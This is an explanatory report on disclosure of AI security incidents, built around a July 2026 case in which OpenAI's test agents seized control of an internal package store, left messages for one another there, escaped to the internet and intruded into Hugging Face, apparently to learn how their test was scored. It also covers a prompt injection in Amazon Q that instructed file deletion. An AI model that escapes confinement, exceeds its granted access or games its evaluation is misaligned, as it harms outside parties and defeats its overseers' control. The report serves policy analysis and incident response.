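# Standard disclosure of AI security incidents and the risks of going without it

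## What is an AI security incident, and who can be told about it?

An AI security incident is an event in which somebody compromises an AI system or something it depends on, or an AI system gains access that nobody gave it. Examples include the theft of a model, the deliberate corruption of training data, and an AI program breaking into an unrelated company's systems.

Disclosure means telling anyone outside the organisation about such an event, privately or publicly. A notice goes to a party that may have to act, such as a customer whose passwords have leaked. A report goes to a regulator, to an exchange where companies pool information, or to an incident database. If disclosure were standard, companies would send notices and reports in the same circumstances, with the same kinds of information, by the same deadlines and through known channels. Companies now mostly decide these things for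 themselves, even though the company that knows most about an incident is often not the one that needs to act on it.

### Target, tool and source

The target of an attack may be the AI system itself. Amazon Q is a coding assistant built around an agent, which is an AI model given the tools and permissions to carry out many steps towards a goal. In July 2025, an update to its extension for a widely used code editor contained a prompt instructing the agent to delete files, shut down servers and remove cloud data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. Amazon's cloud division issued a patch two days later.

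Attacks on AI take many other forms. *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) sorts the main ones by the three properties that computer security traditionally protects: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Evasion attacks alter an input to make the model err, which damages integrity. Poisoning attacks alter the training data, and can damage integrity or, if performance falls far enough, availability. Copying a model without its owner's consent breaches confidentiality, as does using a model's answers to work out what was in its training data.

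In other incidents, an attacker uses AI as a tool against someone else, and the AI does what the attacker wants. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) reports that in August 2026 US agencies warned of intruders using AI-generated scripts to probe Siemens industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery in plants. The agencies said the intruders were disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring software.

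In the newest kind of incident, an AI system carries out the intrusion without a human attacker directing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident together with similar events at Anthropic.

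*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws the lines differently. It proposes one category for AI as the "object" of an attack and another for AI as the "subject" that causes harm through misuse or malfunction. The second category includes both a criminal's use of a model and an agent that breaks loose unprompted. For disclosure, it helps to separate these two cases because different people find out first. The victim of an AI-assisted burglary sees the burglary but may never learn that AI was involved. When an agent breaks loose, its operator may hold a step-by-step record of the intrusion, while the victim sees an unfamiliar visitor in its logs.

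One incident can also involve more than one of these roles. In the Amazon Q case, the assistant was the target, but the files and servers at risk belonged to its users.

### Vulnerabilities, near misses and harm

A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, whether or not anyone has. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. For example, a coding assistant that accepts updates without checking who wrote them has a vulnerability. If an outsider submits a malicious update and a reviewer catches it before release, the company has had a near miss. Once the update reaches users, the company has an incident, even if nobody has lost a file yet.

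Software security has a long-established catalogue of vulnerabilities, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each listed software flaw its own number so that users can look it up and repair it. Bieringer and colleagues argue that AI needs a record of incidents as well. Researchers already know many of the weaknesses of AI models but often do not know whether attackers exploit them in practice, which such a record would help to show. In 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues still found an extensive academic literature on attacks but relatively few documented cases from real operations.

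The phrase "AI incident", without the word "security", usually means something else. The most influential definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and it turns on harm. As Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set it out, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

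- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

If such harm could plausibly follow but has not, the OECD calls the event an AI hazard.

The two ideas only partly overlap. A recruitment model that unlawfully discriminates against applicants causes an AI incident without any security breach. An agent that enters a stranger's server, looks around and leaves has caused a security incident, but in OECD terms it may have produced only a hazard. Bieringer and colleagues combine the two ideas, counting an event as an AI security incident when it actually or potentially affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to one of the OECD harms. That threshold may be sensible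 for statistics, but it is too late for warning people, who should ideally learn about a stolen password before the thief uses it.

The terms are also confusing. Safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability," but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report faults in AI systems, defines both as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

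### Control incidents, and why prompt injection is not one

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave incidents in which AI is the source an official name, "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order told federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

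According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These are measures, explicit or implicit, that the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or maintain human oversight. The actions need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include moving physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outside parties and making unauthorised financial transactions. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

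In the agencies' definition, an action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it, The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. The agencies treat the resulting action as instructed by the attacker. They treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor in the same way. Their definition is meant to cover only agents that departed from their mandate on their own.

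An AI agent might copy a client's files to an outside server because a doctored web page contained instructions to do so, or because the agent had worked out that this was a quick way to finish its task. Only the second case is a control incident. Investigators need the distinction because the first case calls for tracing the attacker and filtering inputs, while the second calls for fixing the model's training or confinement. The distinction doesn't help the client on the first day, since its files have been copied either way and it has the same passwords to change.

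An executive of Mitiga, which sells security services, calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* That is somewhat too strong, since a prompt injection can still be a cybersecurity incident, and the same guidance reminds organisations of their duty to report those. But the definition is a poor trigger for a warning. A company has to establish an action's cause to decide whether it was "uninstructed", which takes time, and the client does not need that answer before being told.

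### Who can see what

Several other organisations usually sit between the people who train a model and the people who use it. One company may fill more than one of these roles, and what each can see depends on the arrangement, but the usual division is as follows.

| Party | What it does | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model and often runs it for others | Training and test records; prompts and outputs on its own service | Effects inside customers' systems; use of copies that others run |
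| Host | Stores or runs models and datasets for others | Accounts, uploads, downloads, server logs | Why an agent did what it did |
| Cloud or tool provider | Supplies computing power, code stores or other services that an agent calls on | Network traffic, requests, the credentials behind them | The prompt or reasoning that led to a request |
| Deployer | Builds the model into a product or a workplace | Its own settings, permissions and audit logs | The model's training; trouble at other deployers |
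| User | Gives the agent work | The answers, and sometimes the damage | Nearly everything else |

The gaps between these views matter more with agents than they did with earlier AI systems. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an incident with a conventional system may involve only one input and one output, whereas an agent takes many steps before the damaging one: it reasons, calls tools, reads and writes its memory, and passes work to other agents. They call the whole sequence a trajectory. Because an agent combines its tools and data sources as it runs, the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. Investigators also can't count on reproducing the events, because AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, as participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 noted. Whoever kept the original records therefore has evidence that others may be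 unable to recreate.

Often that is a supplier. The Mitiga executive observes that when a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor keeps the trajectory and the customer keeps the audit logs of the systems the agent touched. Both are needed, because the customer can see that an account opened 400 files but not what prompted it, and the vendor can see the prompt but perhaps not what was in the files. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the workshop's participants said that resellers, cloud companies and other intermediaries may control both the technical records and the means of repair, and that the channels through which organisations buy AI can limit their access to information during an incident. The participants wanted contracts to include notification clauses and audit rights.

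Developers also lack some of the information they need to fix faults. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which people can use through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. The developer needs to know the model, version, route of access and location, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

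Some victims are outside the chain. By the Mitiga executive's count, about half of the cases in which AI companies' agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing reached an outside party. That party may have no contract with the developer, no support line to call and no reason to suspect that an AI system was involved.

### Five audiences

The party whose systems an intruder entered needs the information soonest and in the most detail. It can lock accounts, save its logs before they expire, and search for indicators of compromise, which are traces of the intruder such as an account name or network address. The US agencies advise notifying parties whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with their response teams.

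The affected company can also notify its customers and downstream platforms. A downstream platform is an organisation whose service depends on, hosts or connects to another organisation's AI system, data or credentials. It may not have been harmed yet, so a notice can give it time to disconnect the service, replace its keys or go back to an earlier version. It can also warn its own customers, whom the original company may be unable to identify.

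A regulator can do little of this hands-on work. It can compare cases across companies, demand answers, and issue a warning under its own name. In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes reporting to an authority from incident response. Reporting is one-way and serves oversight, while response is two-way, happens in real time and involves the affected parties. The Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report can substitute for the ability to respond. Its members have an interest in light reporting rules, but the distinction holds regardless, because filing a report on time does not by itself get compromised passwords changed.

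Other AI developers can check whether their own models and test environments have the same weakness. This matters most for flaws that affect many models. Longpre and colleagues found that people who receive reports of flaws do not pass them on by default, so some developers will not hear of a flaw unless the finder writes to each one separately.

The public is the widest audience and mostly the least able to fix the problem. Researchers can study a published account, buyers can consider it when making decisions, and legislators and journalists can ask why the incident happened. Publication also reaches victims the company has failed to identify. Attackers can read it too, so a public statement may need to leave out details that would be suitable in a private notice.

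### What "standardised" can mean

Companies could agree on any of four things without agreeing on the others. The first is the trigger, the kind of event that a company is required or invited to report. Among the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, some accept only vulnerabilities, CISA's form takes security incidents, and several databases take almost anything. The same near miss can therefore be reportable in one system and out of scope in another. Laws have their own triggers, often tied to serious harm.

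Fields are the items of information in a disclosure. The forms in the same comparison range from 7 fields, in one of OpenAI's, to 53, in one from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Longer forms give the recipient more information, but fewer people finish them. Perset and colleagues chose 29 fields for the OECD, 7 of them mandatory. All of these forms collect information for a developer, an agency or a database. The notices that a company sends to those at risk may need a different common format, because a form designed for statistics may leave out the network address that a recipient needs to search for.

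The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter more than its length. A bill before the US Senate would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. If the 72 hours began at the first suspicion, a report could be due much earlier than if they began once an investigation had confirmed the cause. The Frontier Model Forum warns against timelines too short for thorough analysis. This is a fair objection to requiring a full report within three days, but a much weaker one to requiring a two-line warning.

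A disclosure also needs a channel, meaning an address to send it to and arrangements for passing it on. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers struggled to work out where to send a report, and that developers often had two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Their system, FLARE-AI, produces one machine-readable report that the sender can direct to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. It can deliver only to listed recipients, so if an agent happened to break into a small, unlisted company, that company would still depend on the operator to find out whom to contact there.

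## What did the companies tell each other in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it publicly without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI then asked, as a Hugging Face customer, whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, the two companies compared evidence and realised that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

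The chronology comes mostly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. CrowdStrike, a security company working on OpenAI's side, helped validate key findings, but no independent investigator has published a check of what OpenAI's staff knew and when.

In July the agents were working through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own servers.

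| Date (2026) | What happened | Who told whom |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory | No known notice |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet; around then, an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and message-board activity | No known notice |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, which they allowed to continue | No known notice |
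| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory | No known notice |
| 6 July | OpenAI brought a rebuilt Artifactory online | OpenAI reported a vulnerability to JFrog |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests, and agents reached the internet again | No known notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents operated inside Hugging Face's systems until Hugging Face stopped them | No known notice to OpenAI |
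| 16 July | Hugging Face was still assessing the damage | Hugging Face told the public, and said it had told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved | OpenAI asked Hugging Face about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert on OpenAI's own network led it to start stopping ExploitGym | No known notice |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files | The two companies compared evidence |
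| 21 July | The joint investigation continued | OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible |
| 27–29 July | Both companies were still investigating | Hugging Face published a technical timeline; both companies added details and corrections |
| 26 August | OpenAI finished its main investigation | OpenAI published its technical report |

### What OpenAI had noticed by 6 July

The 27 June alert was about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move around the network. The staff on call still advised that the run did not need to stop.

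Agents had gained administrator access the day before. They kept using it for another week, until their activity overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found the compromise, took the system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Rebuilding the system also wiped the message board.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response were not aware of the board at that time, or of what the messages meant. But other OpenAI staff had recognised the board twice, in late May and on 27 June, so the first failure to pass on information happened inside OpenAI.

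OpenAI judged its own response slightly differently in two documents it published on the same day. In the technical report, it conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should" instead of "could". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, described several warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, stressed that an OpenAI team had known of the internet access since late May.

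An earlier response might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI's best evidence that it could have is a retrospective check of the software that now monitors its agents' written reasoning. OpenAI says the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running at the time. This is plausible, but OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour before it ran the check, so the result may overstate how well the software would have worked.

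OpenAI reported the Artifactory vulnerability to JFrog on 6 July, only a day after finding the compromise. This was its one known disclosure to an outside company before the intrusion. Software companies have long had a routine for such reports, because the vendor is easy to identify and is the party that can fix the flaw. But the report could not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents got out two days later through a different flaw that nobody had known about. On 28 July, the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's notes for a later version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities.

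### Two sets of dates

OpenAI's account of the intrusion begins on 8 July, when agents regained internet access, and places the compromise of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to a summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

The companies mostly measured different periods. Hugging Face had recovered logs from an outside system that the agents used as a base, so its record begins before they entered its own systems. *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes the company's estimate that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside. That fits OpenAI's record, in which Hugging Face's servers first revealed internal information at 04:38 on 11 July, about 58 hours (2.4 days) before the last action in Hugging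 Face's reconstruction.

In a smaller mismatch, OpenAI says the agents first ran code on the outside base at 08:30 on 9 July, six hours after the first action that Hugging Face recovered. The earlier actions may have been ordinary use of that system, which was open to anyone, but neither company explains the gap.

A form with a single "date of incident" box would have hidden the fact that different people needed different dates. Hugging Face's customers needed to know when the agents entered its systems, so that they could check their accounts from then on. The owner of the outside base needed a date two days before that. Anyone judging OpenAI's control of its agents would start on 8 July at the latest, and arguably on 26 May.

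### How the evidence matched

By 16 July, Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and knew that an autonomous agent system had carried them out, but it did not know which model the system used. Its public notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), listed two possibilities: a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated, or an openly available model without restrictions. It did not mention that the intruder might be a developer's own test. The notice advised users to replace their access tokens, and Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties directly.

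When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, each company had half of the explanation. OpenAI had the agents' records but had not connected them with Hugging Face, which had the intruder's traces but apparently no reason to suspect the customer asking about its data.

An alert on 19 July about unusual activity on OpenAI's network prompted the company's own investigation. At first the alert seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. OpenAI followed it up and found an account on an outside storage service, which it calls "Organization 1", where the agents had been keeping files. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to replace them.

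Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account during its own investigation.

None of this evidence was enough on its own. OpenAI could tell from the credentials that its agents had obtained access to Hugging Face, but agents had been collecting Hugging Face credentials from public web pages since May, so these might have come from the same source. They became incriminating because Hugging Face knew that an intruder had stolen the same ones. Hugging Face saw the storage account as one more place the intruder had used, but OpenAI could tie it to particular test runs. The server name was the most direct link, since OpenAI could recognise it as its own.

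The comparison came about almost by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Willison remarked that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled. If Hugging Face had replied only that the credentials no longer worked, the companies might have taken longer to make the connection.

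OpenAI went public the next day, writing in its first statement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). The internal alert concerned OpenAI's own network and came three days after Hugging Face's notice, but a reader could easily have thought OpenAI had caught its agents breaking into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

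### What the companies corrected

The outside base was an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. On 28 July, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agent had accessed Modal's systems. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the agent had used the customer's open endpoint and that nobody had compromised Modal's platform (quoted in Willison, 2026). Hugging Face amended its technical timeline on 29 July to make the same point, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

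This was the most important fact for Modal's other customers, because a break-in to the platform could have put all of them at risk, while one customer's unprotected application did not. Forlini described Hugging Face's amendment as quiet, and anyone who had read only the first version could have missed it. Unlike someone who publishes a blog post, someone who sends a notice to a known list of recipients can send the correction to the same people.

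OpenAI made a correction of its own on 28 July. A week earlier it had described one of the models involved as "pre-release", which suggested that customers might soon use it. OpenAI now said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release and had shut down. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also told *Fortune* that the two models the company had mentioned were part of "a combination", which left unclear whether there were more. The August report attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to two models.

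The agents' apparent motive also changed. In July, both companies said the agents had been looking for the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that within hours of setting up their July message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They had wrongly inferred that the scoring program would also check how they got the answers, and their written reasoning suggests they entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

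The early mistake about motive did little harm to Hugging Face's users, who had to replace the same tokens either way. The uncertainty about Modal could have misdirected other companies' efforts. An early notice can leave out why an agent acted, but it should be careful about whose systems it says the agent entered.

### The organisations OpenAI did not name

The Hugging Face incident affected other third parties besides Modal's customer. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials during the incident to enter four accounts on four publicly available services. They used one account to relay traffic and stage files and another to store data, and they only read from the other two. OpenAI had also found "a few accounts" that models had entered during other tests. It said it would continue to notify the services' owners directly, and did not publish their names.

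The August report describes Organization 1 in more detail but still does not identify it. Agents found a leaked credential for one user's account there and used the account from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI says it has found no evidence of effects on Organization 1's own data or systems beyond that account.

Withholding the name is defensible if the right people got a private notice. The reports about Modal show how quickly the public can mistake a company whose service an intruder used for one the intruder hacked. But OpenAI has not published the dates of its notices, so outsiders cannot tell how long the service owners waited to hear. OpenAI identified Organization 1's account only after the alert of 19 July, so Organization 1 could not have heard from OpenAI until about ten days after the agents first used the account. A promise to tell service owners also does not cover the individual user whose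 credential had leaked.

The delay also risked exposing credentials. The agents had stored them at Organization 1, where some of the agents' files were publicly accessible until OpenAI arranged their removal. Hugging Face had replaced at least two of its credentials during its own clean-up, before OpenAI told it about the copies, which made those two copies useless.

### What the outside investigators could check

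Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

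The investigators' work does not settle who at OpenAI knew what. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its investigation process, the earlier episodes during training and the later compromise of its own network. The period in scope formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the records the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later, so they had little direct evidence on the 27 June alert or the 5 July response. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

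OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the text. It limited direct extracts from the agents' reasoning to 30 to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

In a footnote, the investigators write that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, although they stand by their substantive claims. They deserve credit for admitting this influence, but it is also a reason for caution about any system in which the company under investigation decides whether to let investigators in.

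The argument for voluntary access is that OpenAI gave more access when asked. It had planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The Decoder reported that METR has since urged independent root-cause investigations of misbehaviour by AI agents.

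### Which delays could disclosure have shortened?

Some of the delays happened because one organisation lacked information that another had. Others happened because nobody had noticed the activity, or because the people who noticed it did not realise it was important.

| Delay | Length | Main cause | Could a common format or near-miss duty have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first internet access that an OpenAI team noticed to the discovery of the Artifactory compromise | About 40 days | The observation did not reach the people handling incidents | Possibly, if the duty had forced an internal write-up |
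| From the alert of 27 June to the discovery of the compromise | 8 days | Staff misjudged activity that they had partly understood | Possibly, if they had recognised it as reportable |
| From the agents' entry into Hugging Face to the end of the intrusion | 2.4 days | Neither company recognised the attack in time | No |
| From OpenAI's enquiry to the matching of evidence | 3 days | The companies had not compared traces | Probably, if Hugging Face already had the key traces |
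| From OpenAI's public attribution to its full report | 36 days | The investigation continued | Partly, through dated interim reports |

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody put them together in time. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests. A reporting form would not have helped either company with an attack it had not yet recognised.

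The three days after 17 July are the clearest case for a common format. Hugging Face said in its notice that it had extracted indicators of compromise, but it did not publish them. If it had sent every customer who enquired a list that included the server name or the storage account, OpenAI could have searched its own records that day. Neither company has said when Hugging Face found those two indicators, so Hugging Face may not have had them yet.

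An earlier match would have done little for Hugging Face, which had already removed the agents, but it would have helped OpenAI more. On 19 July, agents still running in OpenAI's tests took administrator control of one of its research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Stopping ExploitGym on 17 July could have prevented this. Sharing traces with customers usually helps the customers, but here it might have protected OpenAI, where the attack came from.

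The case for a duty to report near misses is weaker. The events of early July were at most a near miss for Hugging Face, but they were already an incident for OpenAI, because agents had gained access that nobody had given them. The state laws in force probably did not require a report even of the later intrusion, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS.

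OpenAI opened its security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July. If it had been required to report within 72 hours of doing so, the report would have been due about 57 hours before the agents first obtained internal information from Hugging Face. In that time, the recipient would have had to read the report, see its relevance to Hugging Face and pass it on, and Hugging Face would have had to act. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the responders' findings on 5 July pointed to Hugging Face.

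The duty might have helped more by making OpenAI ask questions internally. OpenAI could have been required to state on a form whether the agents had reached anything outside the company, and whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before. The true answer to both was yes. On 26 May, agents had used six publicly exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users to create material on Hugging Face's platform, though OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion. Looking for the answers might have led the responders to the team that noticed the internet access in May. But they could also have answered "no" in good faith without looking further.

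Reluctance to publish does not seem to have been the main obstacle in early July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that on 20 July OpenAI voluntarily described a separate case, in which it had paused a model that escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. This is only one example, and OpenAI chose when to publish it, but it suggests that OpenAI was willing to talk about an escape once it had recognised one.

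After 21 July, it is harder to rule out that OpenAI was reluctant to share details. Fortune (2026) reported that on 24 July, as AI executives demanded details, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. On 28 July, OpenAI publicly identified Artifactory as the software with the flaw. It had good reason to withhold the name until JFrog had a fix, because attackers could have exploited the flaw too. That reason does not apply to the signals from May and June, which OpenAI first described publicly at Black Hat on 5 August.

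OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who must respond to misbehaving agents, who may stop a test, and who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate". It aims to alert its own staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, but has set no deadline for telling anyone outside the company.

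## How does missing information turn one incident into a risk for many organisations?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face and a few accounts on other services. Other recent incidents have reached hundreds of organisations, including some that had no dealings with the companies where they began. Missing information can leave other organisations exposed for longer than necessary, though it rarely starts such an incident.

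### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Systemic risk usually means the risk that a failure spreads through links between organisations, or hits many at once through something they share. For example, an intruder who steals a supplier's passwords can use them to enter its customers' systems. A flaw in a program that a thousand companies run could let an intruder attack all of them, even if they have never dealt with each other.

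The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly. Its definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers only risks specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they cause, or could foreseeably cause, harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of companies that build on one another's products. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

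The two meanings of "systemic risk" partly overlap. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes the risk of a "chain reaction" that affects a whole city or field of activity, but it also lists harmful bias and disinformation, which can occur without a security breach. In contrast, a break-in at a company that makes sales chatbots can endanger hundreds of its customers even if no highly capable model is involved. That is a systemic risk only in the ordinary sense, the sense that matters for warnings between companies.

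### A shared software component

TanStack is a family of free building blocks for web applications, which developers install from npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Installing one of them ran a hidden program that collected passwords and keys from the computer and sent them to the attacker. OSV's security advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), adds that the program looked up any packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malicious code, so each victim could become a new source of that code.

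To break this path, a company needs a list of the bad versions, the time they appeared and a trace to search for, so that it can work out which of its machines installed a bad version. The maintainers of a component would normally hold these facts, but TanStack's maintainers had no alerts set up for their own releases. According to their account, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, an outside researcher posted a public report at about 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first malicious version appeared. The report named 14 of the 42 affected packages. By about 21:00 the maintainers had confirmed the full list and announced the attack on social media.

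That response was quick, but no notice could have reached everyone in time. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) records the malicious code running on the company's machines at 19:21, within about a minute of publication. The warning was more useful to people who had not yet installed the packages. npm's rules stopped the maintainers from withdrawing most of the malicious versions because other software depended on those packages, so they had to wait for npm's staff to remove them. The maintainers estimated that the wait kept the malware available for hours longer.

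Nobody has published a count of the organisations affected. The maintainers listed the number of downloads as an open question.

People often notice what monitoring has missed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Stolen credentials that work elsewhere

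Stolen credentials remain useful to attackers after the malicious package is gone. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, replaced the credentials it believed it had lost on 11 May, but it missed one. Three days later an intruder used that credential to copy all the company's code and demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. Its investigation found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

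OpenAI was another victim. Its report *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the malware reached two employees' devices and took some credentials from the company's code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an OpenAI app is genuine. OpenAI replaced the certificates as a precaution and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. An attack on a web-development library therefore affected people who use ChatGPT on a Mac.

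An earlier attack, involving the AI chat agent Drift, spread much further. Businesses put Drift, which is owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, on their websites to talk to visitors. Drift held access tokens, which let one program use another without a password, for its customers' accounts on other services. An intruder stole these tokens and used them from 8 to 18 August 2025 to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales and support records. Google estimated that the campaign may have affected more than 700 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift attacks hit Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler*. Nothing suggests that the intruder manipulated the chatbot's AI model. Drift was valuable because it had access to so many other systems.

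Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder searched the copied data for more credentials, such as passwords and keys to cloud services. One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had stored its customer support tickets in Salesforce, and customers sometimes paste keys into tickets when asking for help. Cloudflare (2025) found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text.

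| Date (2025) | What happened | Who could now act |
|---|---|---|
| 17 August | The intruder copied Cloudflare's support tickets | Nobody yet |
| 20 August | Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce and posted a notice on its website | Drift customers who used Salesforce and saw the notice |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare | Cloudflare |
| 27–28 August | Salesloft, then Google, extended the warning to all Drift connections | Drift customers with other connections |
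| 2 September | Cloudflare notified its affected customers | Companies whose keys were in the tickets |

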